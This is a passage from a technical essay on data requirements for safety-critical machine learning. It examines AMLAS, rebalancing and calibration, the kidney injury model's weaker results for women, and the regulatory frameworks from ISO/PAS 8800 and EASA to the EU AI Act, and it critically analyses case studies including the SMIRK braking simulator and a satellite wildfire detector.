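The first three rows agree closely (the first and third are for logistic regression, the second for a neural network). The fourth does not, so a team should measure the shift on its own data before relying on the formula. For heart disease, a true risk of 10% would appear as 47%, a difference large enough to matter to a patient.

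Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports more mixed results from five data sets and two kinds of model built from decision trees. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.530 to 0.546 with SMOTE and to 0.555 with undersampling. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew slightly with SMOTE, from 0.052 to 0.061, but rose to 0.186 with undersampling.

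The gain in F1 may not justify rebalancing. Liu calculated the gain at a threshold of 0.5, and rebalancing has much the same effect as lowering that threshold. Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data and moving the threshold instead, because this leaves the probabilities intact.

Undersampling increased the gap most, from 0.008 to 0.395, on a data set with 34 positive samples out of 2,417. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set shrinking to about 50 samples. The control experiment doesn't establish this, because its 50 samples were also half positive and half negative. Raising the share of positives from 1.4% to 50% could produce a gap of that size by itself.

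The two studies differ on how easily developers can repair the damage. Liu recalibrated the SMOTE models on separate data and reduced the gap to 0.021, well below that of the models without rebalancing. But Liu did not recalibrate those other models, so the lower gap may be due to recalibration alone. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and others in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the problem. Liu also found that the odds formula can correct for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are.

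Both studies used tables of measurements, not images, and both mainly tested making the classes exactly equal in number. An image detector that has to learn what a child looks like from ten pictures may gain more from extra examples than these models did. New pictures of children would also add information that duplicates of old ones don't. A balance requirement for such a detector could set a minimum number of distinct samples for each class, and require a record of each class's share in the data and its expected share in use. Engineers could then use these shares to correct the scores, and calculate the threshold from stated weights for each kind of error.

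### A model trained mostly on men

Hawkins and colleagues give one real example of a missing balance requirement. DeepMind used the records of US veterans, 93.6% of whom were men, to train a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They argue that the developers should have specified the gender balance, because hospitals would use the model for women too.

The original researchers had acknowledged that their model for predicting acute kidney injury did worse for women. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, rebuilt parts of it to see how it would perform in other health systems. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, the AUC among patients with stage 3 injury, the most severe, was about 84% for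 men and 71% for women.

No change of threshold can close that gap, because AUC measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold. Imbalance between classes is different, because engineers can often correct the scores after training if a *class* is too common in the data. If a *group of patients* is too rare, the model may never have learned how the illness develops in them, in which case adjusting its scores would not help.

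It is less clear what the requirement should have been. The data were 93.6% men, which was roughly the operating frequency in veterans' hospitals, so a team that aimed for operating frequencies would have found nothing wrong. The data also included about 45,000 women, since they covered more than 700,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. The data set might therefore have met a minimum count too, and Fierce Biotech warns in its headline that there may be no quick fix.

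A dataset with equal numbers of male and female hospital patients would still contain more male cases of acute kidney injury. *Acute kidney injury is more common in men than women* (2021) found the condition in 11.3% of male and 7.1% of female hospital patients. At those rates, 10,000 men would include 1,130 cases and 10,000 women would include 710, so a team would need about 15,900 women to get 1,130 female cases.

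Fischer (2022) reports in *Google's kidney damage AI yields inferior results in women* that the model overestimated women's risk in certain circumstances. The difference in rates might also explain this, because a model that applied the men's rate to women would overstate their odds by a factor of about 1.7. A large gap is not inevitable, since a newer model for intensive care had a similar AUC for both sexes, about 0.82 to 0.84 (*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, 2026).

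For a model like this, it would make sense to set the requirement on cases within each group and to test each group separately. If the model still performs worse for women, the team can collect more data on them or restrict where hospitals may use it.

### Wildlife signs and speed limits

The stop sign team met DR4, which requires equal numbers of every sign, partly by merging some rare wildlife warnings into one class. Merging evens out the class sizes but adds no images. If five animals had 20 images each, the merged class would have 100, but the detector would still have only 20 from which to learn each sign.

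The team also had "many more speed restriction signs than necessary" and discarded some to keep the classes equal. Paterson and colleagues name confusion between 30 and 60 mph signs as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour, but they refer to speed restriction signs as a single class. If the dataset also treated them as one class, all the speed limits together had no more images under DR4 than the wildlife warnings.

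Either of the other targets would have kept more speed signs, because speed signs are common on the road and some mistakes with them are dangerous. Weighting by harm would probably also have favoured stop signs. The team could have kept every image and reduced the weight of the common classes during training. In Liu's experiments, this reweighting raised the calibration gap only from 0.052 to 0.058, but it hardly improved F1.

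### Which pedestrians count

The team behind the simulated braking system SMIRK is unusual in having compared its data with figures on harm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets out who lives in Sweden, who is involved in collisions between vehicles and pedestrians, who dies in them, and who appears in the data:

| Pedestrians | Population | Accidents | Deadly accidents | SMIRK's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
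| Children and young adults (0–19) | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men (20 and over) | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women (20 and over) | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

The team aimed for a mix like that of the deadly accidents, then raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias. This is a form of weighting by harm, and the table shows how much the mix depends on the measure of harm. If the team had counted all accidents, the share of children would have been more than twice as high. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would also have raised it. Statistics can't show which measure is right, so the safety case should include the reason for the choice.

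Deaths are also an imperfect guide to the data a detector needs. They reflect human drivers' mistakes, traffic speed and the victims' frailty, while a detector may struggle with people whom drivers see easily. The close match for children is also partly a coincidence, because the two sources define children differently. The Swedish statistics include everyone up to age 19, but the simulator's only child figure is a young boy, and many 19-year-olds look more like its adults.

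The simulator offers one child, four men and three women, and the team ran the same number of scenarios with each. This alone explains the split of 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women. The data therefore also meet the target of equal numbers if each of the eight characters counts as a class.

These percentages describe all of SMIRK's data together. The development data contained two of the men, one of the women and no child. The boy appeared only in the verification data, which AMLAS does not require to be balanced. On that data, the model detected 94% of the children and 99.9% of the adults. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover, and within 80 metres the system detected 99.4%. Leaving children out of the development data did little harm in this simple simulated world, but a separate requirement on the age mix of that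 data would have revealed the omission.

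## What aviation, automotive and EU rules ask of data requirements

AMLAS is voluntary guidance from a university. A company that sells cars, aircraft systems or medical devices also has to deal with regulators and standards bodies, whose documents list their own properties for data, sometimes including ones that AMLAS does not name. The documents differ in whether a company must derive its data requirements from safety requirements or only needs to have data requirements.

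### Which documents are binding

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA (2026) has since proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The agency has also proposed formal rules, NPA 2025-07. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly drafting ED-324/ARP6983 for aviation.

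Three more documents apply across industries. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2024), Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, covers data quality management for ML. Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the data used for high-risk AI systems. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B, 2022).

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Force |
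|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Act in force since 1 August 2024; obligations apply in phases | Binding law |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Voluntary specification |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | Published 2024 | Voluntary standard |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Guidance |
| SCSC-153B | Published January 2022 | Voluntary guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Draft guidance |
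| NPA 2025-07 | Published for comment 10 November 2025 | Draft rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Target publication date 31 December 2026 | Draft standard |

Only the AI Act is law. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10 applies directly to AI in medical devices, such as the program that reads X-ray images, but not to AI in cars or aircraft. For those, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under existing vehicle and aviation law. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10. The article was originally due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those in regulated products, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone both dates.

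EASA's rules are unfinished. The aviation news service AIN reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's (2026) paper for a September conference lists the agency's recent work on AI but does not mention a second proposal. The agency's published rulemaking plan takes Issue 02 of the concept paper as its basis, so that issue is a reasonable guide to what the rules may require of data.

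Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA already applies the concept paper's objectives to early projects through special conditions. The concept paper is otherwise only guidance, but these conditions can make its objectives binding on an individual applicant.

ED-324 is late. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date at the end of the year. The first issue would cover only supervised models that do not learn in use, and only up to assurance level C. It would not cover the most critical functions, because aviation assigns level A to functions whose failure could be catastrophic.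 The airport sign detector in Pai's example would probably be covered, since its failure counts as minor.

ISO and IEC have another project, TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025.

### Derived from safety, or only written down

ISO/PAS 8800 has the most explicit rules on where requirements come from. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to the stop sign example discussed earlier. Each AI safety requirement, which is roughly what AMLAS calls an ML safety requirement, "shall" trace either to the safety requirements, assumptions or critical scenarios that the AI system has to deal with, or to the possible causes of a functional insufficiency. A functional insufficiency is a weakness that shows up even though nothing has broken. Heavy rain that makes the detector miss a sign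 would be one such cause. The team also has to justify why the refined requirements are reasonable.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends deriving data requirements from insufficiencies found during operation, alongside safety analyses and a definition of the input space.

DR1 (images like those from the vehicle's camera) and DR2 (only UK signs) had no source among AMLAS's formal inputs, but the input space definition gives them one. In Hawkins's version, the input space has a semantic part, which describes the operating environment, and a syntactic part, which describes the format and characteristics of the images. DR1 could trace to the syntactic part and DR2 to the semantic part.

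The tracing rules that Hawkins quotes apply to requirements on the AI system, so a team still has to derive data requirements from those. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the industry usually specifies large driving data sets. Companies set parameters such as a minimum number of different traffic signs, the amount of driving in each country, and the weather and lighting. They can set all of these without considering any hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, propose linking each AI safety requirement to measurable targets for the data and to evidence that the data meet them. They intend this to supplement existing standards, which they say provide only high-level guidance.

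ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A team could then trace every data requirement to SR1, the requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames, without anyone knowing whether 95% is safe. Hawkins's example gives no calculation for the figure.

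Tracing also does not catch badly worded requirements. Hawkins's version of SR2 requires that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He clearly means that the component should report no stop sign in more than 99% of these frames. Read literally, the requirement allows false detections in up to 99% of them.

Under EASA's concept paper, the applicant "should" (not "shall") capture the requirements on the ML component, define the parameters of its operational design domain (ODD), and capture data quality requirements for all data used in training, testing and verification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) quotes EASA's description of the ODD as a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data. Data requirements therefore come from the operating conditions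 at least as much as from the safety requirements.

In aviation, a "derived requirement" is one that arises during development and may not trace to a higher-level requirement, which is nearly the opposite of what the term suggests. EASA accepts that some data requirements will be of this kind. The applicant should send them to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment, then document the validation of these requirements and any effect they have on safety.

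This procedure could help with DR4, which requires equal numbers of images of each road sign but is not derived from any hazard. The team could keep DR4, but a safety engineer would have to consider its effects, including the loss of the speed limit images the team discarded.

The ED-324 draft also starts at the system level. SAE International and EUROCAE say that requirements set there guide both the quality of the data and the model's performance. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023) suggest how this might work. They categorize the data a component may encounter in operation and identify what each category means for the whole system. Kaakai co-chairs the EUROCAE group drafting the standard, but the final text may not follow the paper.

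According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements on six characteristics. Only one, data completeness, is about the data, and it requires the modelling data to cover the valid input values. The others are properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

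SCSC-153B doesn't require written data requirements. Its objective COM1-3 is "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." The Safety Critical Systems Club reasons that training data contain the requirements only implicitly, so nobody can review them directly, and a team has to argue why its data suit the task. That argument may justify data that a written requirement would forbid. For a detector of British traffic signs, the club suggests that training on signs from continental Europe and the rest of the world may make the model more robust, but DR2 would exclude those images. A team can train on them and still keep DR2 by applying it only to the test data.

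ISO/IEC 5259-3 specifies how an organisation of any kind should manage data quality, but it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". It requires only that data requirements exist, so a company could meet it with requirements written for purely commercial reasons.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. The purpose of a stop sign detector is to find stop signs, which does not determine how many misses are tolerable. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, and Article 9 requires a separate risk management system. But a provider can comply without tracing each data requirement to a hazard.

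European standards bodies are supposed to add the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) is a technical report that surveys research and existing standards, so it sets no requirements. A standard on the quality and governance of data sets, prEN 18284, has been in preparation. Companies that follow such a standard can presume they comply with the article only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

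### The lists of properties compared

The ISO/IEC column in this table uses the *Data quality management guidebook* (2025) from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The guidebook's 24 characteristics seem to follow the ISO/IEC catalogue.

| Property | AMLAS | EASA, Issue 02 | SCSC-153B | AI Act, Article 10 | Japan AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes, as label uncertainty and processing errors | Yes, as freedom from errors | Yes |
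| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Yes | Yes |
| Balance | Yes | Not by name | Not by name | Partly, as "appropriate statistical properties" | Yes |
| Representativeness | Part of relevance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence between data sets | Through separate rules | Yes | Independent team; data may overlap | Not by name | No |
| Integrity | Not by name | Yes | Yes, as control of changes | Not by name | Not by name |
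| Timeliness | Not by name | Yes | Partly, as protection against changing conditions | Not by name | Yes |
| Traceability of origin | Through a log | Yes | Yes, as documented acquisition | Yes | Yes |

Independence means something different in AMLAS, SCSC-153B and EASA's guidance. In AMLAS, the developers must not see the verification data, so that they cannot tune the model to it. In SCSC-153B, a separate team carries out the assurance, but its data may overlap with the developers' data. For safety-related applications, EASA wants a test set that shares no data points with the training and validation sets, although it may accept some overlap for less critical applications.

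None of these is quite enough for video. Suppose a team has 60 frames of each of 200 stop signs and randomly assigns 80% of the 12,000 frames to training and 20% to testing. No frame is in both sets, but each sign has on average 48 frames in training and 12 in testing, so the test mostly measures whether the detector recognises signs it has already seen. The team should assign all frames of a sign to the same set, with the requirement "No physical stop sign in the test data shall appear in the training data." This requires a record of which frames show the same sign.

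A test set can also lose its independence later. EASA warns that a team may need a new test set if it changes its data or training because of poor test results. Otherwise, the developers gradually fit the model to the old test set.

**Integrity** means that nothing has corrupted the data during storage, processing or transmission. Suppose a script shrinks images from 1,920 pixels wide to 1,280 but leaves the labels unchanged. A sign that was between pixels 900 and 960 is now between 600 and 640, but its box is still at 900 to 960, around empty road. A check before the script ran would have found the labels correct. SCSC-153B has a separate objective, COM1-2, for such processing errors. The club also recommends checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it, to help detect samples that an attacker has planted.

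For **timeliness**, EASA asks how confident the applicant is that the data suit the period of intended use. Images of city streets from 2015 contain few electric scooters, for example, and a car sold today may still be on the road in 2040. A team could treat timeliness as part of relevance, because old images may not match the operating environment, but listing it separately makes the team more likely to record a date after which it must recheck the data.

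**Traceability of origin** lets people check the other properties. EASA wants a clear path from the final data sets back to the source data, with every operation reproducible. Without this, an inspector may not be able to tell which camera took an image or whether the rain in it is real. If the data come from outside the company, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage as the origin, provided the applicant explains how the source was managed before that. For a public collection, the origin could be the downloaded files, even if nobody knows the original camera settings.

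Representativeness is the hardest requirement to reconcile with AMLAS. EASA calls for each of the three data sets to be representative and complete, while AMLAS calls for extra difficult cases in the verification data. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of the conditions in which a car meets stop signs. A representative test set of 10,000 frames then contains 100 in heavy rain. If the detector finds the sign in 60 of these and in 99% of the others, its overall score is 9,861 out of 10,000, or 98.6%. It passes the 95% target despite missing 40% of the signs in heavy rain.

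EASA's separate robustness tests, which include adverse weather, should reveal the problem. A team following both documents could estimate overall performance on a representative test set, test difficult cases with a second set, and report the results separately.

EASA's own methods can also conflict. The agency suggests plotting the data in two or three dimensions to judge completeness, and evening out dense clusters and empty spaces. But it judges representativeness by whether the data follow "the right distribution". If 99% of encounters with stop signs happen without heavy rain, a representative data set should have a dense cluster of stop-sign images without heavy rain. The applicant therefore has to decide which property takes priority in each data set.

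### Heavy rain under two frameworks

Take the requirement "The data shall include images of stop signs in heavy rain." ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's concept paper would both accept it as a start and require more work. (EASA does not regulate cars, but its objectives would suit the same detector on an airport vehicle.)

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team first defines heavy rain in the input space, perhaps as 10 to 50 millimetres an hour. Next, it states an AI safety requirement that the detector meet SR1 in that range. This requirement traces to SR1 itself or to a safety analysis showing that rain causes misses. The team also has to justify that the requirement is reasonable. Only then does it specify the images. Following the approach of Abbaspour and colleagues, it would write a measurable requirement and record its source:

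"The training data and the test data shall each include at least 300 different stop signs in rain of 10 to 50 millimetres an hour, at distances up to 80 metres. Source: SR1; rain as a cause of missed signs."

The 300 and the rainfall figures are invented, while the 80 metres come from SR1.

Under the concept paper, rain becomes a parameter of the component's ODD, linked to the corresponding parameter for the whole system. Experts review its range and how it depends on other parameters, such as light. The applicant then sets data quality requirements that go well beyond the number of signs. For the rain images, they might include:

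- The record of each image shall identify the camera, place, date and measured rainfall, and every processing step since.
- Each image shall have the resolution that the detector receives in use, and its box shall be within a stated tolerance.
- A checksum shall show that neither the image nor its label has changed since inspection.
- No sign shall appear in both the training and test data.
- The test images shall be real, with synthetic rain only for conditions that the team cannot photograph.

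If the figure of 300 signs did not trace to a higher-level requirement, aviation rules would class it as a derived requirement, and it would go to the safety assessment. ISO/PAS 8800, at least in the clauses Hawkins quotes, focuses more on why the team needs rain images, while EASA is more specific about how to handle them.

Both frameworks also provide a way to drop the requirement. EASA allows the component's ODD to be narrower than the system's, for example with stricter weather limits. If the detector meets its requirements in only part of the input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report this to the developers of the wider system. In Hawkins's example, a program that prepares the images can also reject unsuitable ones, and the car can then move to a safe state.

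A team that excludes heavy rain may still need images of it, because the car has to recognise when the rain is too heavy. If it uses a learned component for this, that component needs rain images. A rain sensor on the windscreen might avoid the problem, but the team would have to show that the sensor's readings correspond to conditions in which the detector fails.

### Whether four properties are enough

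The four properties cover most of what a team needs to decide about the *content* of its data. Timeliness, format and resolution fit under relevance. Representativeness fits partly under relevance and partly under balance, though giving it a separate name would help avoid the earlier confusion between a relevant sample and a representative set.

Independence does not fit under relevance, accuracy, completeness or balance, because it is a relation between data sets. Two identical sets can each have all four properties. Integrity and traceability of origin concern how data is handled over time, so checking the content once cannot establish them. AMLAS deals with some of this through its rules on separate data sets and its log, but a team that used only the four headings to write its data requirements could miss independence, integrity and traceability. *Artificial intelligence enabled medical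 devices*, a specification for data management, includes integrity, traceability and security alongside accuracy, completeness and representativeness.

Quantity is missing from the list too, although Article 10 requires providers to assess how much data they need. EASA approaches it indirectly by asking for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform in use than in development. One formula in the concept paper uses the number of training samples *N* and the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. Leaving out a small term for the level of confidence, the gap is less than

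√(*d* × ln(2*N* ÷ *d*) ÷ *N*).

If *d* is one million, keeping the gap below 5 percentage points takes about 3.5 billion samples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large. It points instead to bounds calculated from test data, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Pai's calculation of 26,393 samples uses this kind of bound and is a much more realistic basis for a data requirement.

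The Japanese guidebook includes portability and recoverability, which are useful to a company but have little to do with whether a car stops at a junction. A team that had to write a requirement for all 24 characteristics would probably write many that don't address any hazard. A shorter list would make more sense, with AMLAS's four properties for the content of the data plus independence, integrity, traceability of origin and quantity. The justification report could then explain why any of these eight does not matter for a particular component.

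## Whether meeting the data requirements is enough to get a safe model

A team can collect data that meet every requirement under these eight headings and still train an unsafe model. The model's safety depends partly on the data and partly on things no data requirement covers, such as the random numbers that the training program starts from.

### What AMLAS claims for the data

The data requirements justification report must contain an argument that the requirements are "sufficient to ensure it is possible" to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues used this wording in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues kept it in their 2025 argument pattern. Neither group claims that a team whose data meets the requirements *will* get such a model.

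The claim that it is possible to train a safe model on data that meets the requirements is very weak. If a team trains 100 models on the data and 99 fail, the claim is still true because one succeeded. If all 100 fail, the next might pass, so failures alone can never strictly refute the claim.

Because the claim is about the requirements, it should hold for any data set that meets them, including the worst. The stop sign requirements fail this test, because a data set of photographs all taken from 15 metres could meet at least four of the five and still be a poor basis for detecting signs at 80 metres.

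A safety case has to reach a conclusion about the finished model. To get there from the data requirements, a team has to argue that:

1. the requirements cover every characteristic of the data that matters for safety (the argument from coverage supports part of this);
2. the data meet the requirements;
3. training on such data produces the intended behaviour;
4. if it does not, testing reveals the failure before anyone uses the model.

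AMLAS covers training and testing in its later stages, so the weak wording is reasonable as long as the team remembers how much those stages have to add.

### Models that differ although their data do not

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence against relying on training. The researchers compared models that came from the same training pipeline and performed equally well on ordinary held-out data. The models differed only in choices that developers make for convenience, such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that matters in practice. The results varied between models in ways that the ordinary test scores had not predicted.

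Underspecification means that the data and the training method do not determine which of many different models training produces. As an invented example, suppose the stop sign detector can tell a distant stop sign from other red signs either by its shape or by the white line painted across the road in front of it, and the line is visible in 98% of the images with a stop sign. A detector that depends entirely on the line can still find 98% of the signs in those images, more than the 95% that SR1 requires, but it finds none on a newly resurfaced road without paint. The data can still meet all five data requirements, because none of them covers road markings.

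If another model trained on the same images uses the shape and works on the new road, then AMLAS's claim holds for this data set, because a good model could be trained from it. However, the team may still install the model that fails on that road.

Paterson and colleagues describe a situation where this could happen. In the stop sign example, the developers train many candidate models, which differ because training is partly random, and several satisfy the safety requirements on the internal test data. The developers then choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. This could even make them more likely to choose the detector that uses the line, because the line may be easier to see at 80 metres than the shape of a sign nine pixels wide.

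Later researchers have stress-tested models for medical imaging, clinical prediction and language, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025). This study of prostate cancer examines whether a model's predicted risk moves consistently in one direction as a single input changes. If the predicted risk of death fell as a tumour became more advanced, a doctor would have reason to distrust the model even if its overall accuracy was good. A developer can prevent this error by constraining the shape of the model's predictions, but adding more data of the same kind might not remove it.

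The prostate cancer study also mentions a way to look for underspecification without first guessing its cause. Developers train several models with the same pipeline and compare which features each one relies on. If one detector relies on the sign and another on the road, the data allowed both. But the comparison won't reveal the problem if every model has learned to use the white line.

### A wildfire detector that failed over cities

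In a safety case published by the University of York, a model passed its developers' tests and then failed under a condition that the data requirements covered. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS to a neural network that would run on eight small satellites, look for fires in Oregon and send text alerts to the ground. They describe the result as the first fully developed safety case for an ML component.

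The model must find 95% of real fires, falsely report a fire in no more than 52 frames a month, and place no part of a fire more than 6 pixels outside its true boundary. It must do so on five types of land, including urban land, and across specified times of day, seasons, cloud levels, and fire sizes and intensities. That makes 1,800 combinations for images with a fire, and one of the ten data requirements is that the data include samples of these combinations. FIRMS, NASA's existing fire service, makes an average of 52 false detections a month in the whole United States. Using that figure as the limit for Oregon allows as many false alarms in one state as FIRMS produces in the country.

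The team gives a one- or two-sentence reason for each data requirement. The safety argument uses these reasons as evidence that the requirements are good enough to "ensure that the ML safety requirements are satisfied". This is a much stronger claim than AMLAS requires, and the reasons do not support it. For example, the team requires a suitable distribution of samples because over- or under-representing a class would make performance inconsistent, but this does not explain what distribution would be suitable.

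The development images came from the Earth observation satellite Landsat-8, and the team judged that they covered the relevant kinds of land, including cities, with a good balance. In the developers' tests, the model raised no false alarms and missed fires in 8 of 1,000 labelled image tiles. A team from another organisation then tested it on new images, using Greater Tokyo for urban land. The model failed on every urban image, with many false detections, and on only one of the other images.

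Labelling errors may have caused the urban failures, which Hawkins and colleagues do not explain. They report that a set of rules labelled the Landsat images automatically, and that the team expected the rules to mislabel some intense heat in cities as fire. The team accepted this as a small error of a kind common in large data sets. A model trained on such labels could learn that hot roofs are fires. The developers' labelled test images came from the same collection, so a false alarm on a hot roof could count as a correct detection.

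The data requirements would not necessarily have prevented this. One requires correct labels on samples that contain fires, but none explicitly prohibits labelling something else as a fire. Another possible explanation is that Tokyo looks unlike the South American cities in the development data. Testing the model on a South American city with labels checked by hand would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

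The data may also fail to meet a requirement that the team did write, which is that the format of each sample must be representative of the satellite's images, including their resolution. The satellite's frames cover 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres with 2,100 by 1,575 pixels, or 12 to 16 metres per pixel. A Landsat-8 pixel covers 30 metres, so unless somebody resamples the images, a fire will span about twice as many pixels across in the satellite's images as it did in training. In its evaluation, the team mentions the size and spectral range of the images but not their resolution.

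### How much the developers' tests could show

The wildfire model's clean record on false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers counted a false positive only if the overlap score for the area without fire fell below 0.99. Each tile has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, so in a tile with no fire, the model could mark 23 pixels as burning and still pass. At 30 metres per pixel, that is about two hectares, while the smallest fires the model is supposed to find cover a single pixel.

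There were also too few tiles. The developers used the 1,000 labelled tiles and another 1,428 that they checked by eye. If the tiles were independent, finding no false alarms in 2,428 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 0.12% per tile. One satellite frame contains about 1,435 tiles, so at that rate roughly five frames in six would contain a false alarm. The satellite takes a frame every five seconds, and the month's allowance of 52 would last about five minutes. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

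Later, the team ran the model on recorded images of Oregon, using hardware like the satellite's, and people checked the detections by eye. They counted 0, 27 or 96 false alarms among about a thousand detections, depending on how strictly they read the colours. These counts are hard to compare with the limit of 52 because they cover a set of simulated passes rather than a month of operation.

Independent verification found the urban problem, which is a strong argument for keeping verification separate from development. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the model is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this limitation. But the satellites will still photograph Oregon's cities, so the limitation will have no effect unless another part of the system recognises urban areas and discards the alerts from them.

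### What adding data can do

There is also evidence that a well-chosen data requirement helps. In *From Failure to Alignment*, which presents the REAL framework, the researchers put a pedestrian detector called YOLOv5s, trained on COCO (a public collection of everyday photographs), into a simulated car with automatic braking. It consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to trigger the brakes, and fog made detection worse. The researchers then tried several repairs:

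| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger version of the detector | mAP rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled child pedestrians | In scenarios that had failed, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training with 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%; failures with children and in fog remained |
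| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

A data requirement that targets the right weakness but gives no quantity could still have almost no effect. Both the set of 1,000 examples and the set of 50 would satisfy "The data shall include child pedestrians", if the 50 failures included children, but only the larger set solved the problem.

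The experiment does not establish that the images helped *because* they showed children. The images came from the same simulator as the tests, whereas the original training images were ordinary photographs, and the original detector had been unreliable with simulated adults too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on simulated images of any kind. Training another copy on 1,000 simulated adults would have shown how much. The samples were also small, with only five runs for each type of pedestrian in the first fog test. If the repeat had five as well, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

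The researchers blame the larger detector's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

Braking at low confidence worked almost as well as the new images, without any change to the data or the model. A team that finds a weakness therefore shouldn't assume that changing the data requirements is the way to fix it. But braking at low confidence could cause more needless stops, and the researchers give no figure for those.

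Evidence from the other cases is less clear. The wildfire developers found that an early model missed large areas of fire, which they attributed to a lack of tiles whose edges cut through a fire. They got better results after splitting the images into smaller tiles, which also made the data more like what the satellite would process. But they also adapted the model to the smaller tiles, so the change in data may explain only part of the improvement.

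The developers of the simulated braking system SMIRK had to include images of cylinders before their detector could distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. These images apparently helped only partly with similar objects, since the detector still raised false alarms, mostly at cones and spheres, in 0.42% of the internal test images within 80 metres, about four times the limit. Adding a second model that rejects unfamiliar objects brought the rate below the limit.

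### How teams justify their requirements

SMIRK's data requirements justification report consists of a formal inspection of the document in which the engineers set out the data requirements. Reviewers from the organisations in the project each examined this document separately, using a checklist and an assigned perspective. They then met to go through the whole document, the engineers corrected it, and the reviewers who had raised problems checked the corrections.

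Inspection can find missing requirements. An inspection of SMIRK's system requirements, for example, led the team to specify that the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and appearance. The engineers also used the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how many problems remained, with a method that biologists use to count animals. In an invented example, one reviewer finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The two have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate covers only problems that a reviewer has some chance of noticing, so it would leave out the detector confusing cones with people if no reviewer knew that this could happen.

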